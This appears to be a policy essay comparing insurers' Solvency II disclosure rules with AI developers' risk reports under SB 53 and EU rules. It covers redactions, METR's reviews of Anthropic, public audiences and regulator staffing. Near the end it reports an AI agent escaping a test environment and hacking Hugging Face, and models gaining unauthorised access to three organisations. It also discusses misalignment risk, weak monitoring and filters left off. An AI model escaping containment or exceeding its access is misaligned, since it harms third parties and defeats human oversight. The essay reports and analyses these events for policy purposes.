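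## What may be left out of a public risk report?

A developer that publishes a report on a worrying model can still remove passages first. An insurer needs its supervisor's permission to leave required information out of its SFCR, and it can never leave out its capital position. Under California law, a developer decides for itself what to remove, and it can give reasons that the insurance rules don't recognise, such as the danger that a reader would use the information to cause harm.

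### When an insurer may leave something out

Article 53 of the Solvency II directive requires supervisors to let an insurer leave information out of its public report for either of two reasons. The first is that publication would give competitors a significant undue advantage. The second is that the insurer owes secrecy to its policyholders or to someone else it deals with, such as a reinsurer.

The word "undue" matters, because almost anything an insurer publishes helps its competitors a little. Suppose the home insurer from the earlier examples also insures aircraft for a single airline. If it published its results for aircraft insurance, rivals could work out what it earned from that contract and offer the airline a lower price. The supervisor might well accept this as an undue advantage. But the insurer would struggle to justify hiding its results for home insurance, since its competitors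 have to publish the same figures.

Neither reason lets an insurer omit a fact because it would embarrass the company or alarm customers, even if the alarm could start a run. Article 54 of Solvency II addresses that danger by letting an insurer delay some announcements while it restores its capital.

In France, an insurer needs the agreement of the supervisor, the ACPR, before it leaves anything out. As elsewhere in the EU, it must note and explain the omission in the SFCR and put the missing information in the RSR. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, the permission lasts only as long as the reason for it. If the home insurer insured several more airlines, so that nobody could work out its profit on any one of them, it would have to start publishing its aircraft results.

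The ACPR's account of the procedure doesn't include how many insurers request permission to omit information or how many requests it refuses. Anyone could count the approvals with a long search of SFCRs for the required statements, but published reports don't show refusals. EIOPA's yearly count of capital add-ons showed that supervisors rarely used them. A similar count of requests and refusals would show whether insurers have to justify secrecy or whether approval is a formality.

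### What an insurer can never leave out

Article 53(4) rules out any omission of information on capital management. The ACPR lists what this includes:

- the structure of the insurer's capital
- the amounts of the SCR and the MCR
- the options the insurer used to calculate its SCR
- for an insurer with its own model, whatever readers need to understand how the model's main assumptions differ from those of the standard formula
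- any breach of the MCR, or serious breach of the SCR, during the year.

Some of this is useful to competitors. A rival's sales staff could tell customers that the home insurer had fallen below its MCR. An insurer's own capital model may be among its most valuable secrets, but the insurer must explain how the model's main assumptions differ from the official ones. It does not have to publish the model's code or data, so a competitor learns roughly what the model assumes without being able to copy it.

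From 30 January 2027, amendments by the European Parliament and Council will extend the ban to the insurer's risk profile. The supervisor could then no longer let the home insurer leave out the sentence about its dependence on one reinsurer, provided the new rules still require that sentence. The amendments also allow the risk section to be shorter.

### Developers that redact their own reports

California's SB 53 lets a developer remove passages without an official's approval when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, the public or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the full text for five years.

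A developer could therefore write "We have removed two paragraphs on our monitoring system to protect cybersecurity", or say less if it thought even that sentence was risky. A reader who suspects the redaction was unnecessary would have little evidence to check this. The attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably demand the full text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to start one.

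SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring system caught 95 of 100 forbidden actions in a test, but redacts a page about three real incidents that the system missed. The remaining sentences are all true, but together they give too favourable an impression. A court might find this misleading, though the developer could argue that it acted reasonably and in good faith, which is a defence under the same law.

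The EU's code of practice allows a developer to remove material from its public summary to avoid making its safety or security measures less effective, or to protect sensitive commercial information. The second ground is broad, and the developer decides what it covers. But the AI Office receives the full Model Report, without redactions unless national security laws require them, so a developer that cuts too much from the summary withholds information only from the public. In California, an excessive redaction can also keep information from the regulator.

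In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) weighed the harm of publishing a passage against its value to the public, and removed text where the harm was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the redactions. When Anthropic later wrote a similar report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five redacted passages and assessed those redactions too.

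Anthropic's test for redactions can lead to a different result from California's. For example, a paragraph might contain both a minor trade secret and the best evidence that a safeguard works badly. SB 53 lets the developer remove as much as it needs to protect the secret, however important the evidence is to readers. Under Anthropic's test, which weighs the two, the developer would probably publish the paragraph. But a company can change its own policy whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report.

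| Rules | Accepted reasons | Who decides | Who else sees the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II | Undue advantage to competitors; a duty of secrecy | The supervisor | The supervisor |
| SB 53 | Trade secrets; cybersecurity; public safety; national security; compliance with other laws | The developer | Nobody, unless officials demand it |
| EU Code of Practice | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information | The developer | The AI Office |
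| Anthropic's 2025 pilot report | Harm from publication greater than the public benefit | Anthropic | An internal review team and METR |

None of the AI rules has an equivalent of Article 53(4). SB 53 requires a summary of a model's risk assessments and their results, but the power to redact applies to the whole document. A developer might even be able to redact the conclusion if it could show that doing so was necessary.

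### Would competitors gain too much?

The hardest test so far of the competition argument came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had unusually broad access to Anthropic and studied how much the company's AI models were speeding up its research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

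METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, a situation that SB 53's "to the extent permitted" clause allows for.

The missing evidence mattered because the conclusions were open to dispute. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders have to form an independent view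 without most of the best evidence.

Anthropic's reason for withholding information is stronger than the same reason would be in insurance. If a rival undercuts the home insurer on its airline contract, the insurer loses money but the airline gets a cheaper policy. Dangerous AI capabilities may arrive sooner if a rival copies a method that makes AI research much faster, leaving less time to prepare for them. The public could therefore have an interest in keeping that method secret, regardless of Anthropic's profits.

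This argument applies best to methods. If a company published how much faster its research had become, rivals would not learn how to achieve the same speedup, though they might be persuaded to try. Legislators would also learn how quickly they need to act. A company that redacts the figure can argue only that publishing it would encourage competitors, which is a much weaker reason than that it would show them how to catch up.

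When a report describes safety techniques, the fact that competitors can learn from it is often a reason to publish. Ajeya Cotra of METR wants outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. Researchers at AI companies read their competitors' system cards and risk reports to see how they approach problems such as monitoring, but usually find too little detail to be of much help.

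If one company finds a better way to detect model misbehavior, the public benefits when its rivals copy it. The company may lose a selling point, but its competitors' advantage would be hard to call "undue" under Article 53 of Solvency II. A developer that wants to keep a safety technique secret therefore needs a better reason than competition, for example that the technique would stop working if people knew about it.

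Cotra accepts that nobody can publish everything, because staff time is limited and companies' intellectual property needs protection. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it described its methods in an appendix but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of METR's report could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

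### Has the company promised to keep quiet?

Article 53 also covers promises of secrecy. Suppose the home insurer's contract with Reinsurer A forbids either side to reveal the price. The supervisor can then let the insurer leave the price out of its SFCR. The insurer can still say that it buys most of its storm protection from one company, which matters far more to the reader than the price.

Companies can abuse this ground by creating it themselves. An insurer that wanted to hide its dependence on Reinsurer A could sign a contract that made the whole relationship confidential. A supervisor who has to approve the omission can ask why the confidentiality clause is there, and the 2027 ban will remove some of the temptation to include one.

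SB 53 has no general exception for information that a contract keeps confidential. If a bank finds that a developer's model has moved money without permission, and makes the developer promise not to tell anyone, that promise alone does not justify a redaction. The developer would have to show, for example, that the description of the incident contained a trade secret or that privacy law protected some of it. In most cases, the developer could remove the customer's name and leave the description of what the model did.

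Secrecy required by law is different, because the company has no choice. A government laboratory might test whether a model reveals classified information about nuclear weapons. The developer could not publish the questions or the answers, and the government might forbid it to publish the result. Readers would then have to rely on the officials who ran the test, who know the subject better than the developer does.

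### Could a reader use the information to cause harm?

A public AI risk report may need gaps that an SFCR doesn't, mainly because a reader who learns exactly where a model's safeguards fail may be able to get the model's help with a weapon. By contrast, knowing that the home insurer relies on Reinsurer A doesn't help anyone cause a storm. Article 53 has no exception for dangerous information, and insurers seldom need one, because an SFCR doesn't have to include details such as the weak points in their computer security.

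The dangerous information is usually in the details. Suppose a developer tests whether novices with access to its model can plan work on a dangerous virus better than novices without it. The developer can publish how many people took part, how it chose them, how each group scored and how large a difference it would have considered alarming. It should withhold the exact questions and the model's best answers. Readers could then judge the test's design, but someone with the right expertise would have to read the questions in private to check whether they were hard enough to make the test informative.

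Redacting information that is already easy to find protects nobody. The California Legislature used similar reasoning when it excluded from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The rule on redactions has no such limit. A developer could therefore cite public safety to redact facts that are in a textbook, although it would have trouble explaining why the redaction was necessary.

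When a company discloses a problem can matter as much as how much detail it gives. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web considered it the most serious disclosure in the report, although most coverage was about other findings.

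If Anthropic had announced the gap while it was still open, it would have told any malicious contractor that the filters were off. By August the filters had been running again for about four months, so the danger of disclosure had largely passed, but the public still had reason to know about the failure. Security researchers handle software flaws similarly, telling the maker in private and publishing once the maker has had time to fix the flaw.

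An insurer's permission to omit information lasts only as long as the reason for it. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer that redacts a weakness does not have to publish the passage after fixing the weakness, and it may discard the unredacted text after five years.

Some weaknesses should stay secret for longer. Developers use similar safeguards, so an account of a problem that one company has fixed may describe a problem that another company still has. There may also be no complete fix. Models learn from text on the internet, so a detailed description of how a company monitors its models could end up in a later model's training data. A company can try to keep such documents out of its own training data but can't control what other companies use.

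These reasons support withholding a description of how a safeguard fails much more strongly than they support withholding the fact that it fails often. The sentence "Our monitoring missed a substantial share of the actions it was meant to catch" may encourage an attacker, but it doesn't explain how to evade the monitoring. It is also the sentence a company would least like to publish, and outside readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects the safeguard or the company's reputation.

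### What METR saw in the unredacted report

METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report, which covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company's intentions when the stakes were high. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic gave several arguments for the rating. It said the models were unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have a severe, general and undiscovered tendency to work against the company. It also expected its safeguards, including its monitoring of how staff and automated systems used the models, to prevent much of the harm that a badly behaved model might attempt.

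In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion after reading the company's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public could not see. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

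The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have reached METR's overall verdict and still overrated monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on the internal report and did not inspect the monitoring themselves, so they could have been too pessimistic if the examples were unusual, or too optimistic if Anthropic had missed other failures. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access.

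The public report contains awkward admissions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI companies' safety reports, reviews it section by section in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The admissions he discusses include a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring, and another in which Anthropic directly trained a model on examples of bad behaviour during a production run. The report also has an appendix on internal monitoring, with a section on its important limitations. Mowshowitz welcomed the report, presuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

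METR's finding shows why that presumption needs checking even when a company admits a good deal. If Anthropic had removed only details, METR, which read the full version, should have formed much the same opinion of the monitoring as a reader of the public version. Its opinion was lower, so the redactions had also removed evidence.

This made little difference to the overall verdict on the July models, because METR's agreement was based mostly on the models' limited abilities. As models improve, that reason will weaken, and the argument that they are safe will have to depend more on safeguards such as monitoring. The public evidence about those safeguards was too favourable.

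Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since an account of what a monitoring system missed could help an attacker or a model. But it had no comparable reason to hide the implication that its monitoring was weaker than it looked. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto METR's review, and it let METR publish a sentence saying this. It could have put a similar sentence in its own report two months earlier without revealing any more than METR's did.

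Readers learned about the problem only because Anthropic chose not to veto the October review. If Anthropic had vetoed it, the public report would have remained the best available evidence on the company's monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions to their review and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks, though they made minor changes in response to its comments. The November assessment's terms were better for readers in one respect, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its own findings depended on them.

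## Whom does a public risk report serve?

A policyholder has several protections that don't depend on reading a risk report. Courts will enforce the insurance contract, a supervisor monitors the insurer, a guarantee scheme may pay if the insurer fails, and the policyholder can often switch to another company. Someone who has never used an AI model has no contract with its developer and no purchase to cancel, but could still die in a catastrophe that the model helped to cause. That person is probably less likely than a policyholder to read a risk report, but may need its information more.

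### What policyholders can rely on instead

How easily policyholders can leave an insurer depends on what they bought. Debbage and Dickinson (2013), in the Bank of England article *The rationale for the prudential regulation and supervision of insurers*, point out that home insurance is typically renewed often, while many life policies run for very long periods and carry penalties for cashing them in early. A new life policy may also cost far more than the old one if the customer's health has worsened. Participants at a Bank workshop on the subject heard that many policyholders choose on price alone, so it is often unreasonable to expect them to discipline insurers.

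An insurer's solvency matters less to customers covered by a guarantee scheme. EIOPA (2026) describes the EU's schemes as a patchwork, because their coverage varies widely and some countries have no scheme. FWU Life, a Luxembourg insurer that failed in January 2025, had sold policies in other countries. According to a May draft of the same advice (EIOPA, 2026), its customers there could not claim from their local scheme, but a neighbour with a similar policy from a domestic insurer could have. The failure reportedly affected about 250,000 policyholders with policies worth around €300 million, though they may still recover money from the liquidation.

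The draft adds that policyholders often don't know they lack this protection. It also cites a behavioural study suggesting that guarantee schemes could make people more willing to buy insurance. Telling customers that no scheme applies might therefore change which policy they buy, as might a warning that the insurer has breached its SCR or stopped selling new policies. But the European Parliament and Council did not require the policyholders' part of the new SFCR to cover guarantee schemes, so customers would have to find out from other documents whether a scheme applies.

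### The supervisor as a representative

In the early 1990s the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole proposed an explanation for why governments supervise banks, which economists call the representation hypothesis. An ordinary company usually has a large lender that watches its managers and can step in when the company does badly, for instance by refusing a new loan unless it sells a division. A bank borrows mostly from small depositors. As Wolff summarises the argument in *Banking and finance*, they lack the information, the incentive and the ability to coordinate that they would need to do the same. Someone else, usually a public supervisor, has to act for them.

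Tirole's *Financial Regulation* applies the hypothesis to insurers and pension funds too. Plantin and Rochet's *When Insurers Go Bust* calls policyholders the "bankers" of insurance companies and likewise describes them as too dispersed to monitor a company effectively.

Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers, and one of them could spend €500 worth of time studying its accounts and challenging its board. On average, this would save the customers €100,000 in total, 200 times what it cost, but the customer who did the work would get only €1 of that. Each customer does better by leaving the work to someone else, so nobody does it. A supervisor can do it once for everybody, at a cost of half a cent per customer.

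Shareholders also read the accounts, but they may want the opposite of what policyholders want. Suppose an insurer has assets of €1,010 million and obligations of €1,000 million, leaving own funds of €10 million. Its managers consider an investment with an equal chance of gaining €100 million or losing €120 million, an average loss of €10 million. If it succeeds, the shareholders' stake grows to €110 million, but if it fails, they lose only their €10 million. Policyholders gain nothing if it succeeds and are €110 million short if it fails.

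Tirole calls such a bet "gambling for resurrection" in *Western Prudential Regulation*, a 1993 paper that draws on his work with Dewatripont. The remedy is to leave shareholders in control while the company does well and to shift control towards its creditors, or their representative, when it does badly. Solvency II similarly gives supervisors more power over an insurer whose capital falls below its requirements.

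If the supervisor does this well, policyholders gain little from reading the SFCR. They would be repeating the supervisor's work with less expertise and without the ORSA results. The argument is weaker when the supervisor fails, as Equitable Life's did, but even then an ordinary customer would have struggled to notice the problem. Tirole also considers private representatives, such as a rating agency or a large creditor. They would need detailed information, which is a reason to publish technical data but not to write a summary for policyholders.

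The representation hypothesis does not cover everyone a failure can hurt. Tirole acknowledges that it cannot explain the US government's 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG's holding company, or the special rules for firms whose collapse would endanger the financial system. In those cases, the harm spreads to people who never lent the firm money or bought anything from it.

### Readers who do business with the insurer

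Professional readers can often act on details that would mean little to a policyholder.

| Reader | What the reader can do | Facts that could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Sell, or demand a higher return | A fall in the solvency ratio, or heavy reliance on transitional measures |
| Broker | Recommend another insurer | A breach of the SCR, or the lack of a guarantee scheme |
| Reinsurer | Refuse cover or charge more for it | The insurer's past claims and how it chooses its risks |
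| Insurer buying reinsurance | Use a different reinsurer, or several | The reinsurer's capital and its exposure to the same disasters |

The home insurer from the earlier examples needs to know whether Reinsurer A could pay after a severe storm, so it has good reason to read Reinsurer A's report. A respondent to EIOPA's 2019 consultation said that usually only the insurers that pass risks to a captive ask for its SFCR, and that they care mostly about the figures. From 2027, reinsurers will be able to leave out the part of the report for policyholders.

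Many of these readers could manage without a public report. Another respondent pointed out that investors and reinsurers can get detailed information directly from an insurer. A reinsurer can refuse to quote a price until the insurer answers its questions. Publication helps a small broker or private investor more, because the insurer can safely ignore their requests. But even with a public report, a broker may keep recommending a weaker insurer that pays a higher commission.

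### The cyclist who never chose an insurer

Suppose a car hits a cyclist in Lyon, and the driver's insurer is based in another EU country and has gone bankrupt. The cyclist did not choose the insurer and could not have avoided the accident by reading its SFCR. EU law protects people in this position mainly by making sure that someone pays them.

Drivers in the EU must have insurance against injuring others. The minimum cover for injuries is €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per injured person, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*. The insurer cannot refuse to pay an injured cyclist because the driver had no licence. Injured people can also claim directly from the insurer, which is one of several rights they have gained since 1972, according to European Law Blog's *The Amended Motor Vehicle Insurance Directive* (2022).

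If the insurer is insolvent, a compensation body in France pays the cyclist and then reclaims the money from its counterpart in the insurer's home country. The cyclist mainly needs to know which company insures the driver and where to send the claim. National information centres help identify the insurer.

Information about insurers was still useful to legislators. The European Commission evaluated the motor insurance rules in 2017 and identified compensation after an insurer's insolvency as one of four areas that needed changes. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* (2021) then required every member state to have a body that pays in such cases. Injured people did not need to read the evaluation to benefit from it.

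The 2027 rules on SFCRs also partly reflect the interests of outsiders. A captive that insures only its own group may publish figures without any narrative, unless it sells compulsory liability insurance. The legislators probably reasoned that people outside the group depend on that insurance to pay their claims.

People an AI catastrophe might hurt have no comparable guarantee. California's SB 53 does not require developers to insure against a catastrophe or pay into a fund for victims. People at risk therefore have more reason than the cyclist to want the risk reduced beforehand.

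### Five groups with a stake in an AI developer

A frontier developer's report has at least five possible audiences, and a fact that is very important to one may be useless to another.

| Group | What its members can do | Facts that could change what they do |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Switch models, or trust this one with fewer tasks | How often the model misleads people or acts without permission |
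| Business customers | Switch, renegotiate or add their own checks | Failure rates on work like theirs; the chance that the developer will withdraw the model |
| Employees | Resign, object inside the company or go to the authorities | Differences between the published account and what they have seen |
| Investors | Sell, or refuse to provide more money | Likely delays, lawsuits and government orders |
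| People who use no AI | Vote, protest or campaign | The company's own estimate of catastrophic risk, whether it is rising, and what would make the company stop |

Large companies have more influence over their insurer than households do, and an AI developer's business customers are in a similar position. A bank that wants an AI agent to move money can ask the developer for test results under a confidentiality agreement. It should also ask what would happen if the model became unavailable. The Australian insurer HIH dominated the market for a warranty that builders had to have, and when it failed in 2001, much of the construction industry faced disruption, as Debbage and Dickinson describe. A business that relies on a single model could have similar trouble if the developer had to withdraw it for safety reasons.

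Employees often know more than the report contains, so it is mainly useful to them as a record of what the company has told everyone else. SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who manage catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously inside the company, and to update them monthly on the investigation. Legislators removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A contractor who speaks up about a false statement in a report therefore takes a greater risk than a protected employee.

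Investors do not represent the public's interests well. Like the insurer's shareholders, they can lose no more than they put in, so a 1% chance of catastrophe may worry them less than a 50% chance of falling behind a competitor. They might welcome a finding that a model has become dangerous, because it also suggests that the model is very capable. SB 53 does not count losses in share value towards the damage that defines a catastrophe, so the risk assessments it requires are not meant to cover an investor's main concern.

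### People who cannot leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, protesting or voting, which he called voice. For example, a policyholder can let a home insurance policy lapse (exit) or write to the supervisor (voice).

People who don't use AI can't reduce their risk by giving up a product, and moving abroad would not protect them much from an epidemic. Users are in the same position with every model they don't use. An OpenAI customer who cancels a subscription still faces the same risk from Google's models. The risk from OpenAI's models would fall only if enough customers left to make the company more careful, and those customers could create a greater risk by moving to a less careful developer.

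Voice usually takes more information than exit, because a dissatisfied customer can leave without giving a reason, while a person who wants a company or a government to act has to say what is wrong and what should change. A legislator can do little with the complaint that AI is dangerous, but could identify a specific law that might need changing if told that the company's own report shows the risk has risen since February and that no official can order it to stop.

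A company also has less reason to heed complaints from people who cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere. SB 53 requires every transparency report to include a way to contact the developer, so anyone can complain, but the developer loses no revenue by ignoring someone who was never a customer. Non-users will probably have more influence through elections, courts and the press.

California has decided to keep assessments of internal models confidential. A model that a company uses only for its own work has no outside customers, so almost nobody except the company's staff and investors can respond by leaving. Everyone else can only speak up, and the public receives none of the results. Outsiders cannot check claims about internal models, which is a reason to doubt that publication would make those claims more honest, but no reason to think the public needs them less.

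### Should everyone affected have a say?

Political philosophers have a principle that fits people in this position: anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to a basic democratic intuition that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are subject to forces they can hardly control.

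Several writers have applied similar reasoning to AI. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens should be able to deliberate on how AI systems use data, what their algorithms are designed to achieve and how people can seek redress. Its examples include loans and university admissions, where affected people can at least tell that a decision was made about them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which comes closer to catastrophic risk, leaves open which decisions should be democratic, but its candidates include the safety thresholds that increasingly capable models must meet before release. A public vote on such a threshold would mean little if only the developer knew how close its models were to it.

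A well-known difficulty with the principle is that nobody can say who is affected until they know what the decision will be. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded that it must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could be nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading but argues that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of determining who belongs in which democracy. It adds that if rights to participate depend on people's interests, those rights need not be equal. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss whether a person's vote should count for more when a decision affects them more.

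*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* replies that the principle is a claim about who deserves inclusion, based on their essential interests, and not a plan for organising a state. This reply works fairly well for AI catastrophes, because survival is about as essential as an interest can be, and a risk to nearly everyone leaves little need to argue about whom to include. But it remains unclear how billions of people could have a say in one company's decision. Publishing a report is much easier than giving them all a vote, and it lets them use whatever influence they already have.

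But people's right to a say does not by itself require companies to publish their risk reports. People can have a say through representatives who see secret information, as voters do on defence. Anyone who argues for publication on the basis of this right also has to show that people would use the information, or that their representatives can't be trusted to use it for them.

### Would publication help people who use no AI?

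Most of the public will never read a technical report. Few people download insurers' Solvency and Financial Condition Reports, and a developer's account of how it tests for deception is unlikely to be easier to read. But the public can still have a say if journalists or campaigners pass on the few facts that matter to voters, provided the report contains those facts and an outsider can find them. This is a good reason to put the company's estimate of the risk, and any change in it, on the first page.

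Elected governments could instead act for the public, much as a supervisor acts for policyholders. Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning strongly supports this, because people who bear a catastrophic risk resemble small creditors. They suffer if the gamble fails, don't share in the company's profits and cannot easily organise, so they need a capable regulator more than a public report.

SB 53 sets no safety standard that a model must meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the law "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency to ensure safety and accountability. This approach needs someone outside the company to read the reports and respond.

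Representatives can also have their own interests. Tirole warned in 2013 that Europe's national bank supervisors might withhold information from the European Central Bank just when that information should prompt early action. A government that wants its AI companies to stay ahead of foreign competitors could be similarly reluctant to publicise bad news about them. If voters never learn of a warning, they can't judge how well officials handled it.

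Not everyone at risk has a vote. Fung and Gray describe how a decision can profoundly affect the interests of people who have no democratic means of influencing it, because democracies are organised by territory. A nurse in Nairobi cannot vote for California's governor and will never see a confidential summary sent to Cal OES, but she can read a report on a developer's website. Kenya's government can read it too, and might use it to prepare its hospitals or to press for international rules.

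Attackers can read a public report too, which is a good reason to withhold details of how safeguards fail, and voters have no use for those details. Voters need to know how large the company thinks the risk is, whether it has kept its promises and who has the power to stop it, and an attacker would learn little from this. If an important safeguard often fails, and the company has no fix and intends to keep using the model, voters also have a strong claim to know that it fails, because a legislature could then require a better safeguard.

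## Can public readers make up for an understaffed regulator?

California's SB 53 relies on outsiders to react to what developers publish. Campaigners, academics and bloggers who read these documents have found missing reports, vague promises and one apparent breach of a company's own rules. They have had less success getting companies to change, because none of them can order a company to answer a question.

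### How many people work on AI safety?

The EU has the largest known team. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit, while McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

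The safety unit works alongside a regulation and compliance unit. The two units had 71 people and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. By July the Office also had a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate. Applications for such a post had closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant when Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* in 2025.

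Even with the new posts, the two units would have about 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports.

New York has only begun to staff the office that will receive developers' reports. The office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), sits in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's insurance supervisor, and answers to the department's head, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary from the insurance publisher IRMI. On 21 September 2026 the governor announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time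 hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

The attorney general's new enforcement unit had a leader by mid-November and was still hiring, according to EconoTimes. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that the unit will also deal with online scams, privacy and chatbots that could harm children. Only part of its time will therefore go to catastrophic risk.

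In California, Cal OES mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and the attorney general enforces hundreds of other laws. Neither appears to have published how many of its staff work on SB 53.

| Authority | People working on AI | Expertise and money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including over 40 on safety | Mostly technical staff in the safety unit; 60 outside experts |
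| New York's DIGIT | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Deputy director is a technology lawyer; large developers pay fees |
| New York attorney general's unit | Leader named in November 2026; hiring under way | Leader comes from the office's Economic Justice Division |
| Cal OES and California's attorney general | Apparently unpublished | No fee on developers under SB 53 |

The fees could matter a great deal in New York, where DIGIT can charge large developers for the cost of overseeing them and so may be able to grow without competing with schools and hospitals for money. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* shows that the state senator who sponsored the RAISE Act counted the fees among the act's advantages over California's law.

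Its parent department, DFS, is far bigger. The state's 2025–26 budget proposal included 1,441 staff and $471 million for DFS, according to *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), an analysis by PEF, a public employees' union. Many of them supervise banks rather than insurers.

Comparing total headcounts makes the AI regulators look weaker than they are, because DFS supervises roughly 3,000 companies. DFS has about one employee for every two companies, while the EU's safety unit has several for each of the handful of companies that train the most capable models. But an insurance examiner can check a company's figures against a standard formula and hundreds of similar companies. An official reading a developer's argument that its model won't deceive anyone has no comparable formula or set of cases to check it against, and the developer may release another model within months.

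### What regulators have done since August

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, require access to them and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

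The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

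These requests are only a preliminary step, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains, and may never lead to a formal investigation. But companies have a legal duty to reply. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to answer.

In October the AI Office used this power in a harder case. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The Commission was talking to both companies by the end of July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report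 cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

An outside reader who found those documents insufficient could only have said so in public. But the Office's own authority is uncertain here. The AI Act exempts some research, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts testing outside the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test.

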